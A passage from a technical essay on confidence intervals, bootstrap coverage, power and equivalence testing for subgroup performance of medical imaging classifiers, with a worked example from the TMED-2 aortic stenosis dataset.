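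BCa can be even more sensitive, because its bias correction depends on how it counts resamples that tie with the estimate. For 9 out of 10, counting all ties as "at or below" the estimate gives a lower limit of 70%. Counting half of them, another common convention, reduces the percentile used for the lower limit from 5.2 to about 0.1, which lowers the limit to 50%.

### How the methods perform on imaging data

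Measuring coverage requires knowing the true value of a metric, which real test sets don't provide, so André and colleagues ran simulations based on real classifiers. They used 12 classification tasks, including chest X-rays, skin lesions, retinal photographs and breast ultrasound, with 19 trained models for each. For each of the 228 combinations, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's outputs and treated it as the population, so that they could compute the true value of every metric. They then drew 10,000 test sets at each of several sizes, calculated an interval from each and counted how often it contained the true value. The bootstrap intervals used 9,999 resamples. For some metrics, they used fewer repetitions at larger sample sizes to save computing time.

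With 10 cases, the median coverage for accuracy was close to 95% for Wilson's interval, 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for BCa. The median width was about 50 percentage points. Wilson's better coverage didn't come from wider intervals, and its advantage was small by about 50 cases. BCa is the default bootstrap method in SciPy, a widely used Python library, so an analyst who doesn't choose a method may get the one with lower coverage. For AUROC, though, BCa did better than the percentile method in small samples. The basic bootstrap was almost always the least reliable.

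These medians make the percentile method look safer than it is for a good classifier. With ten cases and a true accuracy of 90%, zero-width intervals reduce its coverage to 65%, the same as the Wald interval's.

Narrowing the confidence interval to a width of 0.1 typically took about 250 cases. This agrees with the standard error formula, which gives a width of 0.50 with 10 cases and 0.10 with 250 when accuracy is about 80%. A subgroup would need about 250 patients of its own to reach that width, however large the rest of the test set is.

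Bootstrap confidence intervals reached about 94% coverage with around 50 cases for accuracy, but needed three times as many for balanced accuracy. Narrowing the intervals to a width of 0.05 took about 1,000 cases for balanced accuracy and more than 1,000 for AUROC.

The worst failures mostly occurred in datasets where one class is rare. In samples of 50, André and colleagues identified cases where the percentile bootstrap had unusually low coverage. For accuracy, all of these cases came from imbalanced datasets, as did 18 of the 23 for balanced accuracy. The ISIC 2020 skin lesion dataset, for example, has 117 malignant lesions among 6,541. Six models had an accuracy of 98% on this task, but the coverage of their intervals was between 57% and 59%. Zero-width intervals can explain this low coverage. A program that classified every lesion as benign would be right about all 50 lesions in roughly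 40% of samples, and in those samples the interval would contain only 100%, which is above the program's true accuracy.

Coverage of the bootstrap intervals for balanced accuracy was as low as 8% for a skin lesion model with a true balanced accuracy of 54%. Since the model's overall accuracy was 98%, its specificity must have been close to 100% and its sensitivity about 8%. Only about 7% of samples of 50 would contain a malignant lesion that the model flagged. In most of the other samples, its sensitivity would be zero in every resample, so the interval could hardly reach 54%.

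The simulations are limited because their populations are smoothed copies of real test sets, one of which had only 53 cases, although the main findings held when the researchers changed the smoothing method. The simulations also assume independent cases, so they don't cover subgroups with several images per patient.

### Choosing a method by metric and group size

The *meval* toolbox, released in December 2025, puts much of this into practice by choosing the method to suit the metric:

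| Metric | Method in *meval* |
| --- | --- |
| Sensitivity, specificity, accuracy | Wilson |
| AUROC, more than 50 patients | DeLong |
| AUROC, 50 patients or fewer, or perfect separation | Newcombe |
| Metrics without a built-in formula | Percentile bootstrap |

When a metric needs both classes and there are few patients, *meval* stratifies the bootstrap. Its charts mark groups for which it could not obtain an interval.

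For each patient, DeLong's method finds the share of patients in the other class whom the classifier ranks correctly relative to that patient. It then calculates the standard error of AUROC from how much these shares vary. If the classifier separates the classes perfectly, every share is 100% and the standard error is zero. Newcombe's method avoids this by computing the standard error from possible true values of AUROC, much as Wilson's method does for a proportion.

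The cut-off of 50 counts all patients, but the precision of AUROC depends mainly on the size of the smaller class. The toolbox would still use DeLong's method for a subgroup of 500 patients with 4 positives, unless the classifier separated the two classes perfectly. Analysts using the toolbox should check the number of positives and negatives as well as the total, and could apply Newcombe's method whenever either class is small.

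### Variation between training runs

All these intervals describe one trained model. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images, so repeating it with a different random seed produces a somewhat different classifier. This variation matters for a claim that a training method works well in a subgroup, or if the developer later retrains the model, but not for a hospital that wants to know how well a fixed product works.

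The largest set of measurements in imaging comes from Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 1,500 models in sets of 50, one set for each combination of dataset and network design. Models in a set differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. On breast ultrasound, accuracy differed by up to 16% between models of the same design. Accuracy varied much less on blood cell images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points for one design. Some of this spread reflects the limited number of test images, since two equally good models can make mistakes on different patients. All but two of the models were statistically indistinguishable from the best in their set.

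Overall accuracy can also stay stable while predictions for individual patients change. Lockfisch and colleagues found that the share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one blood cell design to 50% for one breast ultrasound design. In a small subgroup, even one changed prediction can noticeably alter sensitivity.

Lee, Gual-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy*, trained a detector for the parasite that causes Chagas disease five times. On the same 420 test images, AUROC ranged from 0.916 to 0.961, with a standard deviation of 0.019. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a smaller standard error of 0.012 for a test set of this size, but it assumes independent images, and these came from about five microscope slides. By contrast, in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification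 with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026), the standard deviations in accuracy over three seeds were 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, less than the standard error of about 1.1 points for a test set of 656 images.

*A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification* reports an extreme case in classifying Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. The classifier found none of the moderate cases with one seed and 78% of them with another. Its overall accuracy also ranged from 29% to 53%, so this result provides little evidence about better classifiers.

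None of these imaging results compares training runs with different random seeds within demographic groups. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) does this for speech recognition, using six runs. For Black speakers, the group with the worst results, the spread between runs was 2.7 times as wide as the bootstrap interval from a single run. It is not known whether the ratio is similar in medical imaging, but developers can check their own classifier by training it several times and reporting each subgroup's results for every run.

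### Errors in the reference diagnoses

The bootstrap also does not account for labelling errors, because each resampled patient keeps the original reference diagnosis. Lee and colleagues had three epidemiologists re-examine the images on which their best model disagreed with the reference labels, without showing them the label or the model's prediction. By majority vote, the epidemiologists found parasites in 6 of the 11 apparent false positives and no parasites in 3 of the 33 apparent false negatives.

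Correcting those nine labels raises specificity from 92.2% (130 of 141) to 96.4% (133 of 138), which is outside the original figure's Wilson interval of 86.6% to 95.6%. This correction favors the model because it changes only labels that disagreed with the model's output. Correcting a wrong label that the model had matched would lower specificity.

Labelling errors that affect one subgroup more than others are a bigger problem, because they don't average out as the sample grows. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) simulated such errors in mammograms from one manufacturer's scanners. When these scanners supplied most of the images in the dataset, the classifier's sensitivity on those images was 89.8% if the cut-off was set using correct labels, but 51.8% if it was set using the biased ones.

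## An echocardiography example: aortic stenosis detection in TMED-2

Feeney and colleagues tested two published models, SAMIL and PanEcho, on TMED-2 and reported the results by sex and by race and ethnicity. Because the smaller racial and ethnic groups had only a handful of scans in each test set, the way the software handles a few unusual resamples can change a published average by more than the difference between two models' scores.

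### The two models

Huang, Wessler and Hughes (2023) introduced SAMIL in *Detecting Heart Disease from Multi-View Ultrasound Images* and trained it on TMED-2. A typical scan there has 68 images, many of which don't show the aortic valve. During training, a separate program estimates which images show it, and SAMIL learns to give those more weight. Its balanced accuracy on TMED-2's three test sets was 75.4%, 73.8% and 79.4%.

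Huang and colleagues also tested SAMIL on 323 later scans from the same hospital. AUROC was 0.923 (95% bootstrap interval 0.885 to 0.955) for distinguishing some stenosis from none, and 0.717 (0.610 to 0.813) for distinguishing early from significant stenosis. The second comparison used 48 scans with early stenosis and 50 with significant stenosis, many more than any of the smaller racial or ethnic groups in a TMED-2 test set can supply.

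PanEcho does 39 tasks, including grading aortic stenosis. In *PanEcho* (2024), Holste, Oikonomou and colleagues trained it on about a million videos from 25,130 scans. Its AUROC for severe stenosis was 0.98 on later scans from Yale and 1.00 on scans from a hospital in Budapest. The journal version, *Complete AI-Enabled Echocardiography Interpretation With Multitask Deep Learning* (2025), reports the same two figures.

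The preprint also reports "demographic parity across sex and race", but Feeney and colleagues note that it gives no metrics for each group. Yale's test set had 86 scans with severe stenosis, and 19% of the scans in the whole Yale cohort came from non-White patients. If severe stenosis was equally common in every group, only about 17 of the 86 came from non-White patients. The Budapest hospital recorded all its patients as White, so the AUROC of 1.00 there doesn't show how well the model works for patients of other races.

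### How the experiment worked

Feeney and colleagues used all three of TMED-2's predefined splits into training, validation (tuning) and test scans. The original SAMIL networks no longer existed, so the team trained a new one from scratch for each split. They used the published PanEcho model unchanged but had to write some of the image preparation themselves. They chose between versions of that preparation based on PanEcho's results on the validation scans.

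The evaluation used AUROC for distinguishing any stenosis from none and balanced accuracy over three classes. Only AUROC could be compared across the models, because in the three-class task SAMIL groups moderate stenosis with severe and PanEcho groups it with mild.

For each test set they drew 1,000 bootstrap resamples. They then pooled all 3,000 and reported the average and the middle 95%.

### Balanced accuracy by race and ethnicity

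The table shows SAMIL's balanced accuracy in percent, with the number of scans in brackets.

| Group | First split | Second split | Third split | Published average | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 73.8 (105) | 70.5 (100) | 76.8 (106) | 73.6 | 62.7 to 83.8 |
| Black | 33.3 (5) | 83.3 (4) | 66.7 (4) | 62.7 | 0 to 100 |
| Asian | 62.5 (6) | 58.3 (7) | 44.4 (7) | 59.7 | 33.3 to 100 |
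| Latino | 100 (4) | 100 (8) | 66.7 (3) | 88.7 | 33.3 to 100 |

The intervals don't support concluding that SAMIL works worse for Black and Asian patients than for White patients, or best for Latino patients, as the averages suggest. The interval for Black patients covers every possible value of balanced accuracy. If five scans include all three classes, at least one class has a single scan, and getting that scan right or wrong moves balanced accuracy by 33 points. Even for White patients, with 100 or more scans in each test set, the interval is 21 points wide.

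The published averages for the small groups also differ from the means of the three splits. The mean for Asian patients is 55.1%, but the published average is 59.7%. This is probably because the software averages only over the classes present, so the score rises when a resample omits a class that SAMIL classifies poorly. For example, one group contains a single scan, from a patient of unspecified race, and gets a balanced accuracy of 100%.

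PanEcho's balanced accuracy was much lower, at 37.1% for White patients, 38.9% for both Black and Asian patients, and 22.2% for Latino patients. Feeney and colleagues explain that the model assigns too little probability to the two disease classes. Its AUROC remains high because that calculation adds the two probabilities and uses only the ranking of the sums.

The apparent shortfall for Latino patients probably comes from which classes are present in their test sets, not from how PanEcho reads their scans. In the nine test sets for the three small groups, its balanced accuracy is always 0%, 33.3% or 50%. A program that labelled every scan "no stenosis" would get those same values. It would score 33.3% if all three classes are present, 50% if only healthy patients and one disease class are present, and 0% if there are no healthy patients. Latino patients have the lowest average because the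 only test set that scores 0% is one of theirs.

### Women and men

The groups by sex are about ten times as large, with 46 to 74 scans in each test set. SAMIL's balanced accuracy still moved a long way between splits, and also between the test and validation scans of the same split:

| Split | Women, test | Men, test | Women, validation | Men, validation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 89.4 | 60.1 | 68.0 | 79.7 |
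| Second | 71.3 | 75.6 | 75.0 | 71.0 |
| Third | 80.9 | 73.8 | 76.1 | 71.8 |
| Average | 80.5 | 69.8 | 73.0 | 74.2 |

SAMIL did 29 points better for women on the first test set but 4 points better for men on the second. The pooled intervals overlap heavily (62.0 to 94.2 for women, 50.3 to 83.9 for men), and Feeney and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the sexes.

A developer with only the first test set would probably have reached a different conclusion. Assuming each sex had the same class mix as the full dataset and SAMIL was equally accurate in every class, the standard error of the gap was about 8 points, so a gap of 29 points would look highly significant.

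The validation results are a good reason to doubt that the network performs better for women. On the first split's validation scans, the same network with the same weights did 12 points better for men, so retraining can't explain the reversal. Validation scans are a less reliable test because Feeney and colleagues used them to choose SAMIL's settings, but it is hard to see why that would turn a large advantage for women into one for men.

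The AUROC results are more consistent. AUROC was at least as high for women as for men on all three test sets with both models, averaging 0.98 for women and 0.93 for men with SAMIL, and 0.97 and 0.91 with PanEcho. Because both models were tested on the same patients, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be. If one test set happens to contain women who are easy to diagnose, both models will score higher for women.

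PanEcho was not trained on TMED-2, so it could also be tested on the scans set aside for training SAMIL. On those much larger sets of about 360 scans, its average AUROC was 0.87 for women and 0.88 for men.

### An average of 0.82 from three perfect scores

The AUROC averages for the small groups are the strangest figures in the experiment. The table lists the three splits in order, then the published average.

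| Group | PanEcho, by split | PanEcho, average | SAMIL, by split | SAMIL, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 0.93, 0.81, 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.93, 0.93, 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Black | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.50, 1.00, 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Asian | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Latino | 1.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.61 | 1.00, 1.00, undefined | 0.61 |

PanEcho ranked every scan with stenosis above every scan without it for Black patients in all three test sets, but its average AUROC for this group is 0.82, with an interval from 0.00 to 1.00.

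Every two-class resample of a perfectly ranked group has an AUROC of 1.00, so the lower values can only come from resamples that contain only one class. The lower limit of 0.00 suggests that the software gave those resamples a score of zero.

The Latino results suggest the same thing. For the same three scans in the third split, SAMIL's AUROC is marked as undefined and PanEcho's is 0.00. Whether AUROC is defined depends only on the diagnoses, so the 0.00 looks like a placeholder for a missing value. PanEcho's balanced accuracy of 0% on these scans is also consistent with a test set that has no healthy patients.

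The averages provide a more exact check. Let A be the AUROC in a test set and s the share of one-class resamples. In resamples with both classes, AUROC averages out at A. If the rest count as zero, the expected average is

A × (1 − s)

The paper doesn't give the mix of diagnoses for each group in each test set, but with four or five scans there are few possibilities. Suppose the Black patients' scans divide 2 to 3 in the first test set, 1 to 3 in the second and 2 to 2 in the third. The shares of one-class resamples are then 8.8%, 32.0% and 12.5%. For PanEcho, the expected average is

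(0.912 + 0.680 + 0.875) / 3 = 0.82

This mix was chosen to fit PanEcho's average, so the match proves little. But it also has to work for SAMIL, whose AUROC on the same scans was 0.50, 1.00 and 0.50:

(0.5 × 0.912 + 1 × 0.680 + 0.5 × 0.875) / 3 = 0.52

This matches the published figure. The same method gives 0.95 and 0.87 for Asian patients, which also match the published figures for the two models. For Latino patients it gives 0.62, while the published figure is 0.61, a difference small enough to come from the random choice of resamples. Scoring one-class resamples as 0.5 would not reproduce the published figure for Black patients, because PanEcho's average would then be at least 0.84 for any mix of diagnoses.

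This is an inference from the published numbers, since the paper doesn't describe how its software treated one-class resamples. If it is right, the averages are biased downwards, most of all in the smallest groups. The averages for White patients are unaffected because one-class resamples almost never occur among 100 scans. PanEcho does worse for Black patients than for White patients on the published averages (0.82 against 0.89), even though it did better for Black patients in each of the three test sets.

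The same goes for SAMIL's 0.52 for Black patients, which looks like guessing. The mean of the three splits, 0.67, isn't reliable either. With two scans in one class and three in the other, there are only six pairs to rank, and SAMIL ranked half of them correctly.

Skipping the one-class resamples would correct the averages but not the intervals. PanEcho's interval for Black patients would run from 1.00 to 1.00, which is a worse description of 13 scans than 0.00 to 1.00. It is better to count pairs that share no patients, as with the sepsis test in the previous section. The mix above allows at most 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 such pairs. If PanEcho ranks all five correctly, the one-sided 95% lower limit is 0.05^(1/5), or 0.55. Even this limit assumes that no patient appears in more than one test set.

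### What three splits add

Some patients almost certainly appear in more than one test set. The three partitions divide the same 599 scans, and each puts about a fifth of them in its test set. If the partitions are independent, about 62 scans would be in two or three test sets. The test sets total 360 scans counting repeats, of which about 292 would be distinct. Black patients account for 13 of the 360, of which about 11 would be distinct.

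Using three splits therefore gives more information than one, but less than three separate test sets would. It mainly protects against relying on a single unusual split, such as the one where SAMIL did 29 points better for women.

SAMIL's figures are averages over three networks, each trained on a different selection of patients. They describe how well the training method tends to work with about 360 training scans, rather than the performance of the single network a hospital would install. The three networks also aren't independent, since any two of the training sets share about 60% of their scans.

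The pooled interval is harder to interpret. It combines 1,000 resamples from each split, so its limits show how much the result varies from one small test set to another, including any differences between the networks. The average of the three results should vary less. If the three test sets were independent and equal in size, the standard error of the average would be 58% (1/√3) of the standard error from one test set. The test sets overlap, so the true reduction is smaller, but the pooled resamples can't be used to calculate by how much.

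Evaluating PanEcho didn't require the splits, because it is one fixed model that wasn't trained on TMED-2. All 599 labelled scans could have served as a single test set, although choosing the image preparation on some of them would have given PanEcho a slight advantage. The test set would then have included 27 scans from Black patients, 16 with stenosis and 11 without, instead of four or five.

The results on the training partitions suggest how much using all 27 scans from Black patients would help. The three partitions each have 18 to 23 of these scans, and PanEcho's AUROC on them was 0.93, 0.92 and 0.94, with a pooled interval from 0.75 to 1.00. For an AUROC of 0.93 on all 27 scans, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.05. The estimate would still be imprecise, but it would exclude an AUROC near 0.5.

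SAMIL can't be tested this way because it learns from the training scans. Splitting the data into five parts and testing each part with a network trained on the other four would test every scan exactly once. However, the results would come from five networks instead of one, and they would still cover no more than 27 scans from Black patients.

### Insufficient evidence

Feeney and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and conclude that they have insufficient evidence of validity in subgroups defined by sex, race, or ethnicity. They note that the groups were too small for significant results even before correcting for multiple tests.

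The experiment doesn't establish whether either model works worse for any group. The figures that most suggest worse performance, such as SAMIL's 0.52 and PanEcho's 0.82 for Black patients, partly reflect how one-class resamples were treated. With an interval from 0 to 100%, SAMIL could miss most disease in Black patients or work better for them than for any other group.

*Comprehensive aortic stenosis characterization using multi-view deep learning* describes a larger test cohort of 19,206 scans, including 2,142 from Black patients and 2,088 from Asian patients. An analysis of either subgroup could be far more precise than any possible with TMED-2. But only 69 scans are from Native American patients, and only some of those will show stenosis.

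## Comparing two subgroups: power and the meaning of a non-significant difference

Measuring a gap between two subgroups takes more data than measuring performance in either one, because chance affects both estimates. In subgroups as small as those in TMED-2, a test for a difference will usually give a non-significant result, whether or not the classifier works equally well for both.

### The standard error of a difference

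Two subgroups such as women and men contain different patients, so their sampling errors are independent and their variances add up. If the sensitivities are p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ positives,

standard error of the gap = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The standard error of a gap in AUROC or another metric is likewise the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. This rule doesn't work for comparing a subgroup with the whole test set, because the subgroup's patients are in both, so the subgroup has to be compared with the patients outside it. For sensitivity, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* divides the gap by its standard error to get a z value, which is significant at the 5% level if it is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

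Suppose the true sensitivity is 85% in both groups and one group has 20 positives. That group contributes 0.1275/20, or 0.0064, to the variance of the estimated gap in sensitivity. If the other group also has 20 positives, the standard error of the gap is 0.113. Raising the other group to 400 positives shrinks its contribution to the variance to 0.0003, but the standard error of the gap only falls to 0.082. Adding more positives to that group cannot bring it below 0.080, the standard error of the sensitivity estimate in the group with 20 positives.

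### Power

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. A gap is significant if its estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen in 80% of test sets, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.8 standard errors from zero. The table applies this rule to a sensitivity of 85%, with the last two columns in percentage points.

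| Positives in smaller group | Positives in larger group | Standard error | Gap detected with 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20 | 11.3 | 31.6 |
| 20 | 100 | 8.7 | 24.5 |
| 20 | 400 | 8.2 | 22.9 |
| 20 | Unlimited | 8.0 | 22.4 |
| 40 | 400 | 5.9 | 16.6 |
| 100 | 400 | 4.0 | 11.2 |

With 20 positives in the smaller group, the gap must be at least 22 points to be detected, however large the other group is. Adding 20 positives to the smaller group helps far more than adding any number to the larger one.

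The 22-point figure is too low, because the rule uses the standard error for a sensitivity of 85% in both groups. If the smaller group's sensitivity is really 63%, its results vary more, and the usual test would detect the gap only about 65% of the time. Detecting a gap 80% of the time requires a gap of about 26 points. In a group this small, a 10-point gap, which would matter to most patients, would reach significance in about one test set in five. When it does, the estimated gap will be larger than the true one.

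AUROC comparisons have the same problem. In the earlier example with 10 positives, 30 negatives and an AUROC of 0.90, the standard error was 0.068. Comparing that subgroup with a group ten times as large gives a standard error of 0.072 for the difference in AUROC, so the two AUROCs would have to differ by about 0.20 for the test to detect the difference reliably.

In the smallest subgroups, some differences can never reach significance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes a "no-power" zone, where a subgroup is too small to reveal discrimination whatever the observed disparity. In its example, if 30% of people overall receive a negative prediction, a subgroup of 10 needs at least 6 negative predictions to count as disadvantaged. If 40% do, it needs at least 8.

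The same reasoning applies to sensitivity. Suppose the classifier's sensitivity outside the subgroup is known to be 85%, and an exact test allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. In a subgroup with five positives, a shortfall would be significant only if the classifier missed at least four. Showing that sensitivity is higher in a subgroup takes at least 23 positives, because a classifier with a sensitivity of 85% flags 22 out of 22 by chance 2.8% of the time.

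Subgroup comparisons in clinical data often have low power. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) tested whether two types of model differed in how well they ranked patients within each subgroup. Only 57 of 156 subgroups (36.5%) had adequate power.

### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

Readers often compare two groups by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. This is stricter than a test of the difference. Two 95% intervals overlap whenever the gap is smaller than

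1.96 × (standard error 1 + standard error 2)

whereas the gap is significant once it exceeds

1.96 × √(standard error 1² + standard error 2²)

The sum of two standard errors is always larger than the square root of the sum of their squares, so two subgroups can differ significantly even though their confidence intervals overlap. If the standard errors are equal, this happens when the gap between the two estimates is between 2.8 and 3.9 times either one.

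For example, suppose a classifier flags 180 of 200 positives among men and 166 of 200 among women. The 95% Wilson intervals for sensitivity, 85.1% to 93.4% and 77.2% to 87.6%, overlap by more than two points. But the 7-point gap has a standard error of 3.4 points, which gives z = 2.05 and p = 0.04.

Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, showed that under standard assumptions, two confidence intervals that don't overlap imply a significant difference, but overlapping intervals don't rule one out. An analyst who relies on overlap will therefore miss real differences more often than one who tests the difference directly. Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing two means. If the 95% intervals just touch, p is about 0.01, and they can overlap by about half the length of one arm (the distance from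 the estimate to a limit) before p reaches 0.05.

It is better to report an interval for the gap itself. Suppose the classifier flags 340 of 400 positives in the larger group (85%) and 14 of 20 in the smaller one (70%). The gap is 15 points, with z = 1.80 and p = 0.07. Newcombe's method of combining the two groups' Wilson limits gives a 95% interval from −1 to 37 points. This interval includes both a slightly higher sensitivity in the smaller group and a sensitivity 37 points lower.

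### How many patients a comparison needs

Developers can also start from the gap they want to detect and work out how many patients they need. Walston and colleagues did this for studies of commercial products that detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays. With two groups of equal size, the number of positives needed in each is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

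Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities to tell apart, and p is their average. The part with 1.96 is for significance at the 5% level, and the part with 0.84 is for 80% power. To tell a sensitivity of 95% from one of 85%,

n = (0.8316 + 0.3514)² / 0.1² = 140

If 10% of patients have tuberculosis, that takes 1,399 patients of each sex, or about 2,800 in total.

This is the standard power formula for comparing two proportions, although the supplement by Walston and colleagues calls it the "Wilson CI equation" and Osaka Metropolitan University's press statement about the study, *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026), repeats the name. Wilson's formula gives an interval for one proportion and has no term for power. The confusion is understandable because, coincidentally, estimating a single sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points also takes about 140 positives.

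The supplement describes the calculation as having a "half-width" of 5%, meaning that the two sensitivities are 5 points above and below 90%, at 95% and 85%. A reader could easily conclude that 140 positives per sex are enough to detect a 5-point gap, when the gap is really 10 points. Detecting a 5-point gap, between 92.5% and 87.5%, takes about 563 positives per sex. Correcting for several comparisons would raise these numbers.

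The supplement also has a version for unequal groups, where k is the size of group 2 divided by the size of group 1. The expression gives the size of group 1, although its layout suggests that it gives the size of group 2. With k = 10, the result is 68, so group 1 needs about 68 positives and group 2 needs about 680. Someone who followed the layout would plan for 7 and 68.

Walston and colleagues applied the equal-groups formula to 21 datasets from 16 tuberculosis studies and found that 14 (67%) were at risk of being underpowered for a comparison by sex. Using each study's reported sensitivity instead of 90% replaces one of the 14 datasets with another but doesn't change the count.

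The number of patients with tuberculosis matters more than the size of the dataset. One dataset had 5,887 patients but a prevalence of 0.3%, so it would have needed 51,489 patients of each sex. Another had only 774 patients, but a third of them had tuberculosis, and its 396 men and 378 women were close to the required 420 of each.

The formula assumes the disease is equally common in both groups, which often isn't true of tuberculosis. *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* (Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues, 2024) tested a classifier on 1,827 patients in Zambia, 53% of them women. About 17% of the men had tuberculosis but only 5% of the women, so the estimate of the classifier's sensitivity in women depends on roughly 49 patients. At that prevalence, a study would need about 2,800 women to include 140 with the disease.

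Walston and colleagues offer the calculation as an illustration, and a dataset that is too small by this standard could still reveal a gap much larger than 10 points. But sex divides most datasets roughly in half. If two thirds of these datasets are too small to compare the sexes, those datasets are unlikely to support comparisons involving a group that makes up 5% of patients.

### From "not significant" to "no difference"

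Many published subgroup analyses report no significant difference and treat the matter as settled. Researchers rarely spell out the reasoning, but it goes roughly like this:

1. If the classifier worked worse for one group, the test would have found a significant difference.
2. The test found no significant difference.
3. Therefore, the classifier works equally well for both groups.
4. Therefore, it is suitable for use in both groups.

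No test is certain to detect every gap, so a non-significant difference does not show that the classifier works equally well in both subgroups. An analyst can say only that the test would probably have detected a gap of at least a certain size. In a subgroup with 20 positives, that size is more than 20 points, so a non-significant result is some evidence against a very large gap but almost none against a gap of 10 points.

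The non-significant result should only slightly reduce belief in a gap. Suppose that before the test, an analyst thinks a 10-point gap and no gap are equally likely. The test comes out non-significant about 79% of the time if the gap exists and 95% of the time if it doesn't. Learning only that the result was non-significant should therefore lower the probability of a gap from 50% to 0.79/(0.79 + 0.95), or 45%. With 80% power, the probability would fall to 17%.

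The counts behind a non-significant result can even be more likely with a gap than without one. In the example with 14 of 20 positives flagged, p was 0.07. A classifier whose true sensitivity in the subgroup was 75% would flag exactly 14 in about 17% of test sets. With a sensitivity of 85%, the same as in the larger group, it would do so in 5%. The result is almost four times as likely with a 10-point gap as with none, but a paper that reports only significance would list it as "no difference".

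*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes the same mistake in clinical trials. In one trial comparing two treatments for bleeding from enlarged veins, the researchers enrolled 100 patients, although they had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of producing a significant result if the difference they were looking for existed. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the 95% confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

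Altman and Bland also give an example where the mistake delayed a useful treatment. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, only five found a significant effect. Pooling the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%.

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) compared a classifier's performance between groups of simulated patients on 16 simulated diseases. They measured the gap between groups as the larger of the differences in sensitivity and false-positive rate. Between age groups, the gap averaged 0.11 and was not significant for any disease. However, the smallest age group had about 30 positives, enough to detect only gaps of about 0.33 or larger. Roy and colleagues conclude that the result is not evidence that the classifier treats age groups equally.

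A difference smaller than the detectable gap can still be significant. For race, the detectable gap was 0.60, but an average gap of 0.27 was significant for 11 of the 16 diseases. The formula uses only sensitivity in the smallest group, while the test is based on the largest gap between any two groups and also covers false positives. The detectable gap is therefore useful for judging how cautiously to read a non-significant result, but it is a poor reason to dismiss a significant one.

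Even equal performance across subgroups doesn't by itself show that a classifier is suitable for any of them. A classifier that misses 40% of positives in every group has no gap in sensitivity, but it may not be suitable for anyone.

### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test reverses the usual starting point. It assumes that the gap is at least as large as a margin fixed in advance, and the data have to show otherwise. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the most common version, two one-sided tests (TOST). With a margin of 5 points, an analyst would:

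1. Test the hypothesis that the subgroup's sensitivity is at least 5 points lower than the other group's.
2. Test the hypothesis that it is at least 5 points higher.
3. Conclude that the groups are equivalent only if both tests reject their hypothesis at the 5% level.

This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves out 5% at one end.

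If both sensitivities are truly p and the margin is δ, the number of positives needed in each group for 80% power is

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test. The 1.282 is larger than the usual 0.84 because either test can fail, so each one's chance of failing is limited to 10%. At a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 points, each group needs 617 patients with the disease, or about 6,200 patients in total at 10% prevalence.

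| Margin | Positives per group | Patients per group at 10% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ±10 points | 154 | 1,540 |
| ±5 points | 617 | 6,170 |
| ±3 points | 1,713 | 17,130 |
| ±2 points | 3,854 | 38,540 |

These figures assume a true gap of exactly zero. If the true gap is 2 points, the estimate will tend to fall closer to one end of the margin, and a 5-point margin requires about 1,240 positives per group.

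Small groups can't pass an equivalence test with a margin of ±5 points. With fewer than about 195 positives per group, the 90% interval for the difference in sensitivity is wider than the margin even if both observed sensitivities are exactly 90%. With 20 positives in the smaller group, the interval extends at least 11 points each way, however many patients the other group has.

If the only concern is that the classifier might work worse in the subgroup, a non-inferiority test is enough. It doesn't test for better performance, and it needs about 445 positives per group instead of 617. Kazemzadeh and colleagues used one to compare their classifier with radiologists, with a margin of 5 points fixed in advance. At one cut-off, the classifier's sensitivity was 1.8 points higher than the radiologists', with a 95% interval from 3.3 points lower to 6.4 points higher. The lower limit was within the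 margin, so the classifier was non-inferior at that cut-off.

The trial's comparison of women and men was exploratory and had no margin. AUROC was 0.84 for women (0.77 to 0.91) and 0.86 for men (0.83 to 0.90), which the paper describes as similar. Those intervals imply a standard error of about 0.04 for the difference, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.06 in favour of women to 0.10 in favour of men. The trial therefore doesn't show that the true AUROCs are similar, even though the estimates are.

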